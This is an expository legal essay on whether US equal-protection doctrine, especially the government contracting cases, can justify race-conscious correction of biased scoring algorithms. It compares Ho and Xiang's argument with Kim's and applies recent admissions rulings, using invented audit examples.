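# Government contracting cases as a legal basis for algorithmic fairness audits

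## What the law asks when government uses race, and what a fairness audit does

The government contracting cases are US court rulings on programs that favor minority-owned firms when a government buys construction work, goods or services. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning, measure whether software that scores or sorts people serves some groups worse than others, and look for ways to fix it. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) argued that a government agency that corrects a biased algorithm by taking race into account should defend itself with the contracting cases, because it would lose under the better-known cases on affirmative action in university admissions. Daniel Ho teaches law at Stanford University, and Alice Xiang headed fairness research at the Partnership on AI, a research group, at the time.

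### Strict scrutiny

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids any state to deny a person "the equal protection of the laws", and the Fifth Amendment puts the federal government under the same duty. For most distinctions, such as limiting a benefit to people below a certain income, a government needs only a rational basis. But when it distributes benefits or burdens by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. The test is the same whether the program aims to help a racial group or to harm it, and it applies even where race is one factor among several. *Equal Protection* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of a grant program that prioritizes veterans, people with disabilities and members of a racial minority, where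 the racial preference alone triggers strict scrutiny.

Suppose a state wants to prefer Black-owned and Asian-owned builders. To show a compelling interest, it needs evidence of discrimination against each group of firms in its own construction industry. The general history of American racism is not enough. If the evidence holds up, a court considers whether the program is narrowly tailored. Judges examine whether officials tried race-neutral measures first, and whether the target reflects the number of qualified minority firms in each trade and region or just the state's population. They also look for waivers and an end date, and consider how much other bidders lose.

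*Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the Supreme Court's ruling against race-based admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, lists only two compelling interests outside the admissions setting. One is remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. The other is preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The Court repeated the list in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts. Only the remedial interest might be available to an agency with a biased algorithm.

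Courts apply a somewhat milder test to classifications by sex, but a real statistical pattern still may not be enough to justify one. Ho and Xiang cite *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Court struck down a higher drinking age for men. Police had arrested 2 percent of the men in the age bracket for driving under the influence, compared with 0.18 percent of the women. When a variable is a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts different treatment, courts do not assume that its predictive value justifies its use. People who build predictive models tend to make that assumption about any variable.

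### Two readings of equal protection, and two kinds of discrimination

A disagreement about the purpose of equal protection underlies the doctrine. Under the anticlassification view, equal protection forbids sorting people by race for any reason. Under the antisubordination view, it exists to undo the disadvantage of groups and may allow race-conscious measures to do so. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal school segregation, fits either view because segregated schools both sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior.

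Seattle's school district used race as a tiebreaker for places in oversubscribed schools whose mix of white and nonwhite students differed by more than 10 percent from the district's own. An anticlassification advocate would see children being sorted by race, while an antisubordination advocate would see a district trying to integrate its schools. The Supreme Court struck the plan down in 2007, and Ho and Xiang count that ruling among the signs of a sharp turn toward anticlassification. A pure anticlassification rule would bar all racial remedies, but the Court did not go that far, so the contracting cases still stand.

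Civil-rights statutes also distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a North Carolina power plant with a history of both. Until 1965, the company practiced disparate treatment by employing Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. It then opened those departments to existing workers who had a high school diploma or, a little later, passing scores on two general aptitude tests. The rule was the same for everyone, but 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In a separate case, 58 percent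 of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule were doing the work satisfactorily. Because the company could not show that its requirements measured ability to do the jobs, the Court held them unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination.

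The Constitution reaches less far. As the Congressional Research Service explains, an unintended effect on a racial group does not trigger strict scrutiny.

An employer can commit disparate treatment by trying to correct a disparate impact. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued the city. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had acted because of race, and that only a "strong basis in evidence" of liability for disparate impact could have excused it. The Court took that standard from its constitutional cases, including *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the leading contracting case. It also left employers free to consider racial effects while they design a test, before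 anyone takes it. An agency that finds a racial gap in a scoring tool already in use and tries to fix it is in a position similar to New Haven's.

### What an audit measures

A fairness audit measures how an algorithm's results or errors differ between groups, without yet changing anything. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that gets the loan, job or benefit. Error rates are harder to measure because the auditor has to compare each decision with what the person went on to do, or would have done.

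Take a public lender that scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves everyone above a single cutoff. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants approved | 700 | 300 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 640 | 250 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 91% | 83% |

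The true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay. It is 640/800 (80%) for group A and 250/500 (50%) for group B, so a creditworthy person in group B is much less likely to get a loan. In other settings, the harmful error is a false positive. Stanford HAI's *A Legal Approach to "Affirmative Algorithms"* (2020), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, cites a model for predicting which defendants will reoffend. The model wrongly labeled Black defendants "high risk" at twice the rate of white defendants.

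A real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so the auditor has to estimate that part of the table. Disputes over an audit are often about this estimate.

Bias correction comes after the audit and changes the data, the model or the cutoffs to reduce a difference that the audit found. One method, which Ho and Xiang use as their main illustration, gives each group its own cutoff so as to equalize true positive rates. In the invented case, the lender would lower group B's cutoff until it approved 400 of the 500 creditworthy applicants. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80 percent. But if reaching 400 took 520 approvals in all, repayment among group B's approved applicants would drop from 83 to 77 percent, further below group A's 91. Closing one gap can therefore widen the other. Ho and Xiang loosely describe the method as equalizing "repayment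 rates", though they define the quantity as the true positive rate. They acknowledge elsewhere that the field's many definitions of fairness can be incompatible.

The legal question is who gets treated differently. After the correction, two people with the same score can get different answers because they belong to different groups. The audit needed to know each applicant's group, but it treated no one differently because of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, collecting racial data rarely raises an equal protection problem, because no one gains or loses a benefit as a result.

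Deleting race or sex from the data does not prevent bias, because other variables carry the same information. Amazon once built a résumé-screening model that, according to Stanford HAI, did not distinguish male from female applicants. The model still learned to mark down résumés that mentioned women's colleges, because the company had hired few engineers from them. Leaving out race or sex can also do harm when no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of elective computer science courses an applicant has taken. Suppose minority students take fewer of these courses because they feel alienated in them, so that the number is almost unrelated to their talent. A model without data on group membership applies the majority's pattern to everyone and rejects strong minority candidates. Including group membership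 makes the model more accurate and, on many definitions, fairer. Ho and Xiang's figure uses synthetic data, so it shows how the effect can arise but not how common it is.

### The thesis in five premises

Ho and Xiang's case for the contracting route comes down to five claims.

1. Courts will treat bias correction as a racial classification. Most methods use the protected attribute to shift a score, a weight or a cutoff, which is close to what the University of Michigan did when it gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Court struck that system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003).
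2. The diversity cases, the admissions rulings from *Bakke* (1978) to *Fisher* (2016) that accepted diversity as a compelling interest, cannot accommodate such a correction. They required individualized consideration and ruled out a fixed weight for race, whereas any preference inside an algorithm is a number.
3. The contracting cases can accommodate it. Governments have reserved contracts for disadvantaged firms, set goals such as 5 percent of contracts for minority-owned businesses, and adjusted prices so that a minority-owned firm can win with a higher bid. When courts rejected such programs, Ho and Xiang say, the weakness was usually in the evidence and not in the use of numbers.
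4. The contracting cases reward assessment. A government needs a strong basis in evidence before it acts, which gives it a reason to collect data on its own record. In a shorter account for the Partnership on AI, *From Affirmative Action to Affirmative Algorithms*, the two wrote that these cases "incentivize assessment, rather than blindness, of bias".
5. An institution can trace bias to its own conduct and size the correction to match. Had Michigan found, for instance, that its preference for the children of alumni cost minority applicants 20 points on average, it would have had an empirical footing for the 20 points it gave them.

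These claims need different kinds of support. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, disputes the starting point, arguing that taking race into account while removing bias need not be discrimination that calls for an affirmative-action defense. If that is right, an agency can make many corrections without citing a contracting case. The claim about rewards is partly about how officials behave, so reading judicial opinions cannot settle it. Whether an agency's own contribution to a disparity can be separated from everyone else's is mostly a statistical question. Ho and Xiang called the doctrine unstable and conceded that an agency unable to connect a bias to its own past may have no authority to correct it.

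All five claims are about correction, so an audit alone needs no affirmative-action defense. The contracting cases matter to audits indirectly, because an agency may correct only the discrimination it can prove, and an audit can help provide that proof.

### Which contractors, and which governments

"Contractor affirmative action" can mean preferences for minority-owned firms in the award of public contracts, the subject of *Croson* and the cases that followed. The thesis depends only on this meaning. The term can also mean duties that the federal government placed on its contractors as employers, whoever owned them. Executive Order 11246, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, barred these companies from discriminating against their workers and required them to run affirmative action programs, according to The National Law Review's *OFCCP Unveils Regulation Changes Winding Down Federal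 Contractor Affirmative Action* (2025). (OFCCP is the Labor Department office that enforced the order.) The revocation did not change the constitutional rulings on minority-owned firms. Ho and Xiang do not always distinguish the two meanings. They trace affirmative action back to presidential mandates in federal contracting, and they describe their line of cases as running "from contractor to employment settings".

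*Croson* was about a city, Richmond, Virginia, but several of Ho and Xiang's examples are federal, including a Defense Department program that adjusted bid prices. The Court later settled, in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), that federal racial classifications must pass the same strict test.

The Constitution binds governments, and private companies answer to statutes that follow constitutional doctrine in part. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act follows it closely. Harvard is a private university covered by Title VI because it takes federal money, and the Supreme Court judged its admissions by the standards of the Equal Protection Clause. Title VII, which governs employment, follows constitutional doctrine less closely. The Supreme Court carried the strong-basis standard into Title VII without deciding that the statute and the Constitution must agree in every respect. Title VII also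 reaches disparate impact, which equal protection does not, and leaves more room for voluntary plans. An employer can point to a "manifest imbalance" in its workforce and adopt a temporary program that does not unnecessarily burden other workers. Credit law is stricter about the method in the lending example. Ho and Xiang read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on race-based decisions as prohibiting separate cutoffs by race. They therefore offer their argument mainly to government bodies and warn that the analysis may differ for private ones.

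## When correcting for bias counts as treating people differently by race

The first premise of the contracting argument is that courts will treat bias correction as a racial classification. That is right about some methods and probably wrong about others, because the people who build a model can take race into account at very different points. A public lender that wants to narrow a racial gap in its approvals has roughly these options, from the least legal risk to the most:

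1. Measure approvals and errors by group and change nothing.
2. Build several models that never use race, compare their results by group, and adopt one with a small gap.
3. Use race while training the model, so as to steer it away from a gap, but withhold race when the model scores new applicants.
4. Give weight to something that tracks race, such as an applicant's neighborhood, in order to shift the results.
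5. Use race in the decision itself, most plainly by setting a separate cutoff for each group.

The ranking is approximate. Courts look at the purpose of a policy as well as its wording, so the lender's reasons can make options 2 to 4 safer or riskier.

### Separate cutoffs

A hypothetical lender approves applicants who score at least 620. Groups A and B each have 100 creditworthy applicants, of whom 80 pass in group A and 60 in group B. To equalize the two rates, the lender lowers group B's cutoff to 590, so that 80 pass there too. Twenty more creditworthy people now get loans, along with some applicants in the same score range who will default. But an applicant with a score of 600 now gets a loan in group B and is turned down in group A.

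The lender could make the same decisions by keeping a cutoff of 620 for everyone and adding 30 points to each score in group B. A separate cutoff is therefore equivalent to a points system, and it closely resembles the 20-point bonus that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz*. Ho and Xiang write that if the same chart showed admissions scores instead of credit scores, the method would be "functionally indistinguishable from affirmative action".

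The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids the method in credit. For employment testing, Ho and Xiang cite the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which outlawed "race-norming", or adjusting aptitude test scores or cutoffs by race. Kim points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that this ban covers only hiring and promotion, and that a model that works from résumés and other existing records may not count as an "employment test". Kim still expects close scrutiny for any method that uses race to reach a fixed distribution of results, such as taking the top 20 percent of scorers within each racial group, because the Court has long worried about quotas.

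Ho and Xiang find little support in the case law for an argument a lender might make, that separate cutoffs are more accurate because the score means different things in the two groups. The Supreme Court did not let a pension plan charge women more, although women in the relevant population lived five years longer than men on average. Wisconsin's highest court accepted separate risk-assessment models for men and women in *State v. Loomis*, but the defendant had raised a due process claim, not an equal protection claim.

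### Race as one factor, and race in training only

Some scholars defend subtler methods by arguing that a model with hundreds of variables treats race as one factor among many, as the University of Michigan's law school did when the Supreme Court upheld its admissions program in 2003. Ho and Xiang think a court is highly unlikely to agree. Michigan's undergraduate system, which the Court rejected the same year, also considered grades, test scores, essays, residency, alumni ties and athletics. A model can have many inputs and still give race a lot of weight, and if the defense worked, it would permit almost any use of race in a large dataset. Correction methods also tend to give race a role that no other variable has. For example, a fairness constraint requires the model to satisfy a condition during training, such as near-equal error rates across racial groups.

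Another defense is that race is used only in training, an approach computer scientists call a disparate learning process. Race helps set the model's weights, but the finished model scores new applicants without it. According to Kim, some vendors of applicant-screening software advertise that they work this way, probably to signal that they comply with the law.

Ho and Xiang concede that these methods look more race-neutral, but object that they can amount to disparate treatment in practice and can reduce both accuracy and fairness. Their hiring example, in which elective computer science courses predict job performance only for the majority group, shows why. In an illustration with invented figures, majority engineers who took one elective go on to earn a performance rating of 5 out of 10, and those who took five earn a 9. Minority engineers average 8 however many they took, and most took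 one. A model that doesn't use group membership has to give the number of courses the same weight for everyone. Since most of the data come from the majority, it predicts something close to 5 for a minority candidate with one course who would in fact perform at 8. Developers can use race in training to shrink that weight, but then the model ranks majority candidates less accurately. Only a model that uses group membership when it makes predictions can give the courses weight for one group and none for the other.

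Ho and Xiang argue that narrow tailoring should favor models that use race. They compare possible models on accuracy and fairness, and reason that for most models that ignore race, another model would do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Blindness to race is therefore "rarely the least restrictive means".

This is a better argument for the policy than for its legality. A judge who applies strict scrutiny treats the racial classification itself as a harm and asks whether officials tried race-neutral measures first, so that judge could accept everything on the chart and still prefer the less accurate model. The argument also matters only after the agency has shown a compelling interest, and accuracy is not among the few that the Supreme Court has recognized.

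### Kim's case that much of this is not discrimination

Kim, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, starts one step earlier. Affirmative-action doctrine exists to justify treating people differently by race, so a court needs it only after finding that someone has done so. Kim grants that Ho and Xiang may be right about separate cutoffs but thinks they extended the conclusion to race-aware methods in general. (Kim has the same complaint about Jason Bent, a legal scholar who argued in 2020 that employers should defend fairness constraints as voluntary affirmative action under Title VII.)

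In employment law, a white plaintiff has to show that his race caused an unfavorable decision. An employer's wish for a fairer process does not prove that. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man sued after his employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool of candidates and then hired a woman. The national search had probably lowered his chances, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him because having to compete with more qualified people was not a legal harm.

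Kim finds a similar threshold in constitutional law. Strict scrutiny applies to racial classifications, which sort individuals by race, and not to every policy that officials adopt with race in mind. Justice Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote against Seattle's school tiebreaker, wrote separately that districts could still consider race when choosing sites for new schools, drawing attendance zones and recruiting students. He thought these measures were unlikely to require strict scrutiny, since none treats a particular student differently because of a racial label.

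Many corrections to a model look like Kennedy's examples. Suppose supervisors' ratings in the training data run lower for Black employees than for equally productive white employees. A developer who discovers this and drops the ratings has acted with race in mind. But white candidates lose only the advantage the faulty ratings gave them, and the new model treats no one differently by race. Kim takes the same view of collecting more data on an underrepresented group.

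The choice of what to predict can matter even more. Kim cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical help by predicting the cost of their care. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When the researchers predicted chronic illness instead of cost, the algorithm was similarly accurate and the racial gap was much smaller. A hospital that makes this change corrects a mistake about who is sick and does not need to prove that it once discriminated. Justice Powell left room for such corrections in a footnote to *Bakke*, which Kim thinks lawyers have overlooked. He wrote that if a school considered race only to cure established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance, one might argue that there was no "preference" at all.

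Kim's other main argument is that there is no single correct baseline. To prove that a race-aware model caused a loan denial, an applicant has to say which model would otherwise have been used. Developers choose the data, the type of model, the variables and the outcome to predict. Even with those choices fixed, using a different random sample of the training data or removing one other person from it can reverse the result for a particular applicant. Two models can be equally accurate overall and disagree about many people. On this view, no one is entitled to the result that any particular model would have produced.

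This works well for a model still being built, but less well after an audit of a model already in use, because the old version provides a baseline for comparison. A rejected applicant can ask the agency to run her file through the old version to see whether she would have passed.

Kim is least certain about models that use race at prediction time without setting separate cutoffs. In one hypothetical example, unstable housing predicts reoffending much better among white defendants than among Black defendants. A model that uses race as an input can therefore give housing less weight for Black defendants. Some white defendants will then look riskier and others less risky, depending on how stable their housing is, so Kim argues that race alone does not determine anyone's outcome and that the practice should be lawful.

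The Seattle case counts against this. The Supreme Court struck down the district's tiebreaker even though it could favor white or nonwhite students, depending on the school's racial imbalance. Kim also wrote before the Court's 2023 ruling on Harvard's admissions, which held that race may never operate as a negative or as a stereotype. A model that treats the same transcript or address differently for people of different races could be challenged on both grounds.

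Kim's argument is partly practical. If every race-aware step needs an affirmative-action defense, cautious employers and agencies will stop looking for bias. The defense also fits criminal justice badly, because jail is not a scarce good, and a tool that stops overstating Black defendants' risk takes nothing from white defendants. It also requires proof of an agency's past discrimination, but algorithmic bias is usually the unintended result of a poor modeling choice.

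### *Ricci* as the test

*Ricci v. DeStefano* is the Supreme Court case closest to the situation after an audit. The racial gap in New Haven's promotion exam results was so wide that no Black firefighter would have been promoted, but the Court still found that the city lacked the strong basis in evidence it needed to discard the results.

On the broad reading, an employer may consider race while it designs a tool, but once the tool has produced results, changing it because those results differ by race counts as a decision based on race. According to Ho and Xiang, some people take the case to mean that no one may correct an algorithm for bias after deployment. An agency that audited a working system would then need strong evidence that the system was illegal before it could fix what the audit found.

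The narrow reading depends on the firefighters' injury, which the Court found in their "high, and justified, expectations." New Haven had announced that the exam would decide promotions, and some candidates had spent considerable time and money preparing for it. Kim argues that these circumstances are highly unusual. People do not study for a credit model or a résumé screen, which mostly work from records that already exist, and next year's applicants have no claim to this year's formula. The Court also did not object to New Haven's earlier race-conscious steps. The test's designer had deliberately surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the job, and each oral exam panel included minority members.

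Ho and Xiang also favor the narrow reading, so the two sides of this debate agree about *Ricci*. The reading is persuasive for changes that apply only to future applicants. It gives much less protection to an agency that rescores people it has already scored and ranked, since New Haven did nearly the same thing. The case in between, where people have applied under published criteria and are still waiting for an answer, could be argued either way.

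### Race-neutral means for racial ends

If using race openly is legally risky, a developer may use a proxy for it instead. Ho and Xiang describe a method that evens out a model's treatment of different types of names, which often indicate race, without using race itself. They thought such methods carried less legal risk but were easy to game, and that a court might recognize them as indirect ways of using race.

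In older cases, courts were fairly relaxed about governments using indirect means to help racial minorities. The Supreme Court did not object to a Texas law that admitted the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, although the legislature wanted more minority students and relied on many schools being segregated. In *Croson*, Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, wrote that a state could favor small or new businesses to help firms that past discrimination had shut out. In 2016, a federal appeals court applied only rational-basis review to a federal program for "socially disadvantaged" business owners, because the statute did not define the term by race.

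Somin and Wilcox (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination in Public Contracting*, take an anticlassification position and argue that a neutral rule chosen for a racial result is as unlawful as an openly racial rule. Both work at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents plaintiffs in several of the lawsuits on this question. They point to the literacy tests and grandfather clauses, neutral on their face, that Southern states once used to keep Black citizens from voting. They rely on *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court told judges how to look for a hidden racial purpose. Judges consider whether a policy weighs more heavily on one race, what led up to it, whether officials departed from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time.

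Somin and Wilcox would apply this to zip-code preferences, to essays that invite applicants to reveal their race, and to preferences for "disadvantaged" owners when officials adopt them for racial reasons. After a federal judge blocked the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, the agency asked minority owners to write short essays about discrimination they had faced. Somin and Wilcox regard the essays as a likely proxy for race. They accept help for small firms that ignores the owner's race, such as San Diego's bid discounts and mentoring for small local businesses. Scalia proposed something similar, but he expected the policy to help firms that discrimination had kept out. Under the *Arlington Heights* test, the same bid discount could be lawful in one city and unlawful in another, depending on why each city adopted it.

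Motive is usually hard to prove, but a machine-learning project leaves good evidence of it. Somin and Wilcox point out that federal definitions of economic disadvantage are a poor proxy for race because they include people with a net worth of up to $850,000. A developer who searches thousands of variables for the best proxies for race will find much better ones, and the code will record the search.

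Recent rulings on proxies for race involve admissions to selective public schools. Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for its best-known high school and reserved most places for the top 1.5 percent of students at each middle school. These changes reduced the number of Asian American students. The Fourth Circuit upheld the plan in 2023, partly because Asian Americans still had more than their proportionate share of places. Boston gave most seats at three schools to the students with the highest grades in each zip code. The First Circuit accepted that the city wanted to change the schools' racial makeup but found no discriminatory purpose.

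The Third Circuit was less forgiving in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, in an opinion by Hardiman (2026). Philadelphia had automatically admitted qualified applicants from six zip codes to four selective high schools, while other qualified applicants entered a lottery. Most residents in five of the six zip codes were Black or Hispanic. The official whose office picked the zip codes swore that she had looked only at which ones sent the fewest students to the schools, and had not considered race. But the school board had earlier set a target of raising the Black and Hispanic share of eighth graders who qualified for selective schools from about a third to at least 52 percent by 2026, which would bring the group closer to the makeup of the population.

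Hardiman separated how the district chose the zip codes from why it wanted a zip-code preference at all. Officials may adopt a policy knowing it will have racial effects, since "mere awareness" is not enough for a claim, but not if those effects are even part of their reason for adopting it. The target, the officials' statements about racial equity, and an announcement made the day before applications opened could together persuade a reasonable factfinder that the district wanted racial proportionality. The court sent the case back to the trial court to decide the policy's purpose and impact, rather than striking the policy down.

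Civil rights groups had defended Philadelphia with an argument much like Kim's. The old process left much to principals' discretion and, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, turned away more than a fourth of the Black and Latino students who met the minimum test score, while admitting students of other races who did not. Advancing Justice – AAJC's summary of the groups' brief described the new policy as an effort to fix a process that had denied students an equal opportunity to compete. The court in *Sargent* did not reject that argument, but it left a jury free to disbelieve it. The ruling also weakens Kim's point about baselines. The parents could sue without proving that their children would have won places under the old rules, because having to compete in a race-based system is itself an injury.

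For a developer, the 52 percent target is the most worrying part of the case. A fairness constraint that requires approval rates to be within five points of each other across racial groups is also a written numerical goal, and a plaintiff would not need to search old speeches to find it. Kim had anticipated a similar problem, writing that a model built to produce proportional results is vulnerable, while a developer who can explain that a variable was unreliable or reflected past discrimination is in a much better position.

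The Supreme Court has now taken up the question. Montgomery County, Maryland, admits students to selective middle-school programs by a lottery open to those who score at or above the 85th percentile on a test, calculated separately for groups of schools with similar poverty levels. According to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) from the Association for Education Fairness, the parents' group that sued, students at the wealthiest schools needed a score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district to enter the lottery for the science programs, while those at the poorest schools needed the 60th. If the county chose that system for racial reasons, as the parents allege, it comes very close to setting separate cutoffs by race, with school poverty as the proxy. Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) presents the policy as a response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

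A federal district court dismissed the parents' case because they had not alleged that Asian American students' share of the places was lower than their share of the applicants. The Fourth Circuit affirmed for that reason alone, without reaching the question of motive. In the lending example, white people might make up 50 percent of applicants and 65 percent of approvals. If the lender then adopted a model to bring in more Black borrowers, and the white share of approvals fell to 55 percent, a white applicant would have no claim under this rule, even if the lender's emails proved its motive.

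Appeals courts disagree about both parts of the rule. According to Hardiman's opinion, the Seventh and Eighth Circuits treat a discriminatory purpose as sufficient, while the Third and several others also require a discriminatory impact. The parents' petition adds that the Second and Third Circuits will find an impact even when the group keeps more than its share of places. On October 19, 2026, the justices agreed to decide whether a plaintiff must show harm measured against the group's share of the applicant pool, according to Ilya Somin's (2026) *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*. Somin thinks the Fourth Circuit's approach would allow deliberate discrimination against Asian Americans and other minorities. (His wife, Alison Somin, co-wrote the article on proxies.) The justices had declined to hear two similar cases since 2023, according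 to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. If they side with the parents, an agency that picks a race-blind model for its racial results will lose its safest defense, that the complaining group still does well.

### Which uses need the contracting cases

A government body that uses race in individual decisions needs a remedial justification, and the contracting cases are the obvious place to look for one. Separate cutoffs by race use race in this way, and models that weigh the same facts differently by race probably do too. But even a sound constitutional defense would not help where a statute forbids the practice. Ho and Xiang's main example is unlawful in credit and employment testing for reasons unrelated to *Croson*.

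An agency does not need the contracting cases to justify repairing bad data, choosing a better outcome to predict or dropping an unreliable variable, as long as it can give a reason for the change that would make sense whatever its racial effect. To that extent, the first premise of the contracting argument is too broad, and Kim is right about a large share of what developers do. The uncertain cases are proxies, fairness constraints in training, and the choice among race-blind models by their racial results. An agency that uses any of these to reach a racial proportion should expect to need a remedial defense if someone sues. How often it will need one depends on the Montgomery County case.

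An audit that doesn't correct for bias needs no legal defense. Kim reports that when plaintiffs sued to stop the census from asking about race, a district court distinguished collecting demographic information from using it to classify people and did not apply strict scrutiny. Justice Kennedy included tracking enrollment and performance by race in his list of permissible measures.

Litigants can use an audit as evidence of why an agency later made a correction. Philadelphia relied on a 2017 study by the Pew Charitable Trusts, which found that some neighborhoods sent few students to the selective schools, and Judge Hardiman accepted that the study supported the district's account of its motives. The district's "equity lens" review of its policies helped the parents' case. In Montgomery County, consultants reported large racial disparities in admissions and recommended comparing students with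 peers from similar backgrounds. Association for Education Fairness now cites their report as evidence that the county sought racial balance. An agency will find it easier to defend a correction if its audit traced the gap to a faulty variable than if the audit only reported the gap and proposed a numerical target.

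## The university admissions cases and the reward for not measuring

The second premise of the contracting argument is that the university admissions cases cannot accommodate bias correction. Ho and Xiang add a claim about incentives. They credit the contracting cases with encouraging institutions to assess bias instead of practicing "willful blindness", which implies that an institution governed by the admissions cases is better off not assessing its bias.

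Lawyers give that phrase a narrow meaning. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a person is willfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning of it. A benefits agency would fit the definition if its staff suspected that a scoring tool was rejecting qualified Black applicants and for that reason decided not to check. Ho and Xiang use the phrase more loosely. Their shorter version for the Partnership on AI warns against "turning a blind eye to protected attributes, including the use of demographic data", which could describe any of three practices:

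- **Not using race.** The institution leaves race out of its decisions.
- **Not stating the weight.** Race counts, but nobody writes down how much.
- **Not measuring results.** The institution does not check how its decisions or errors differ by group.

The admissions opinions gave universities a strong reason not to state how much weight they gave race, some reason not to use race at all, and much less reason not to measure results. Of these three practices, only the failure to measure results is willful blindness in the legal sense, and it also matters most for audits.

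### From *Bakke* to *Fisher*

The medical school at the University of California, Davis reserved 16 of the 100 places in each class for members of certain minority groups. Allan Bakke, a white applicant, sued after the school rejected him. In *University of California Regents v. Bakke* (1978), four U.S. Supreme Court justices would have upheld the program as a remedy for the effects of past prejudice, and four thought it violated Title VI. Justice Powell, who cast the deciding vote, rejected the program but allowed universities to consider race in other ways. Universities across the country then modeled their admissions on his opinion.

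Davis offered four justifications. Powell dismissed the goal of having more minority doctors as plain discrimination if it meant reaching a set percentage for its own sake. He was willing to assume that better medical care for poor communities could be a compelling interest, but the school's only evidence that such communities lacked doctors was a newspaper article. He agreed that a state has a substantial interest in undoing "identified discrimination", but only after a court, a legislature or a competent agency has found a violation of the Constitution or a statute. He considered discrimination by society in general too vague an injury, "ageless in its reach into the past".

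Davis had made no such findings, and Powell thought it was in no position to make them. Its mission was education, and he did not think "isolated segments of our vast governmental structures" could make these judgments without a mandate and criteria from the legislature. Ho and Xiang add that the medical school was fairly new and had no discrimination of its own to cite. Powell's point about authority could also be a problem for an agency with a biased algorithm. A county benefits office might have excellent statistics on its software and still have to show that it has the power to make a finding of discrimination. A California Law Review article, *SFFA*, argues that Powell's view of racial remedies as dangerous and divisive later curtailed efforts to remedy discrimination well beyond admissions.

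Powell accepted the remaining interest, the educational benefits of a diverse student body, because he saw choosing students as part of a university's academic freedom, which the First Amendment protects. But he meant diversity much broader than race, so reserving seats by race did not serve that interest. He preferred Harvard's approach, in which race could be a "plus" in an applicant's file. In Harvard's example, a committee with a few places left might choose a Black applicant from a poor family, with weaker grades but great energy, over the high-achieving child of a Black doctor if it had already admitted many students like the doctor's child and few like the other applicant. A white applicant with extraordinary artistic talent might be chosen over both. The importance of any quality could vary from year to year with the mix of applicants.

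The University of Michigan's undergraduate college tried to do something similar with points. An applicant needed 100 out of 150 for guaranteed admission. Being Black, Hispanic or Native American was worth 20 points, Michigan residency 10, and having a parent who was an alumnus 4. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), Chief Justice Rehnquist returned to the artist in Harvard's example. Even if her talent rivaled Picasso's, Michigan would give her at most 5 points, while both of the Black applicants would get 20 before anyone had considered what either might contribute. The 20 points decided the outcome for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. The university argued that it had too many applications to judge each one individually, but the Court held that administrative difficulty did not justify the system.

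On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the admissions program at Michigan's law school, which received about 3,500 applications a year for 350 places. The school wanted a "critical mass" of minority students and read each file as a whole, without giving race a fixed value. Justice O'Connor wrote that individualized consideration "demands that race be used in a flexible, nonmechanical way". The school often admitted white applicants with lower grades and test scores than minority applicants it rejected, and she took this as evidence that it actually gave weight to other kinds of diversity.

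In *Fisher v. University of Tex. at Austin* (2016), the last of the diversity cases, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a hybrid admissions system. Texas filled as much as three-quarters of its freshman class by high school rank. For the remaining places, a trained reader scored each file from 1 to 6, considering leadership, work, family circumstances, race and other factors. The university combined this score with one for two essays and set the result alongside an index of grades and test scores. Other officials, who did not know any applicant's race, then chose a cutoff and admitted everyone above it.

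### What a university gained by not knowing

A university could avoid strict scrutiny of its admissions by ignoring race. If it used race, it had to seriously consider race-neutral alternatives and, by the time of *Fisher*, prove that they would not work about as well at tolerable expense. This burden gave universities a real reason not to use race, but the Court still allowed them to, and many did.

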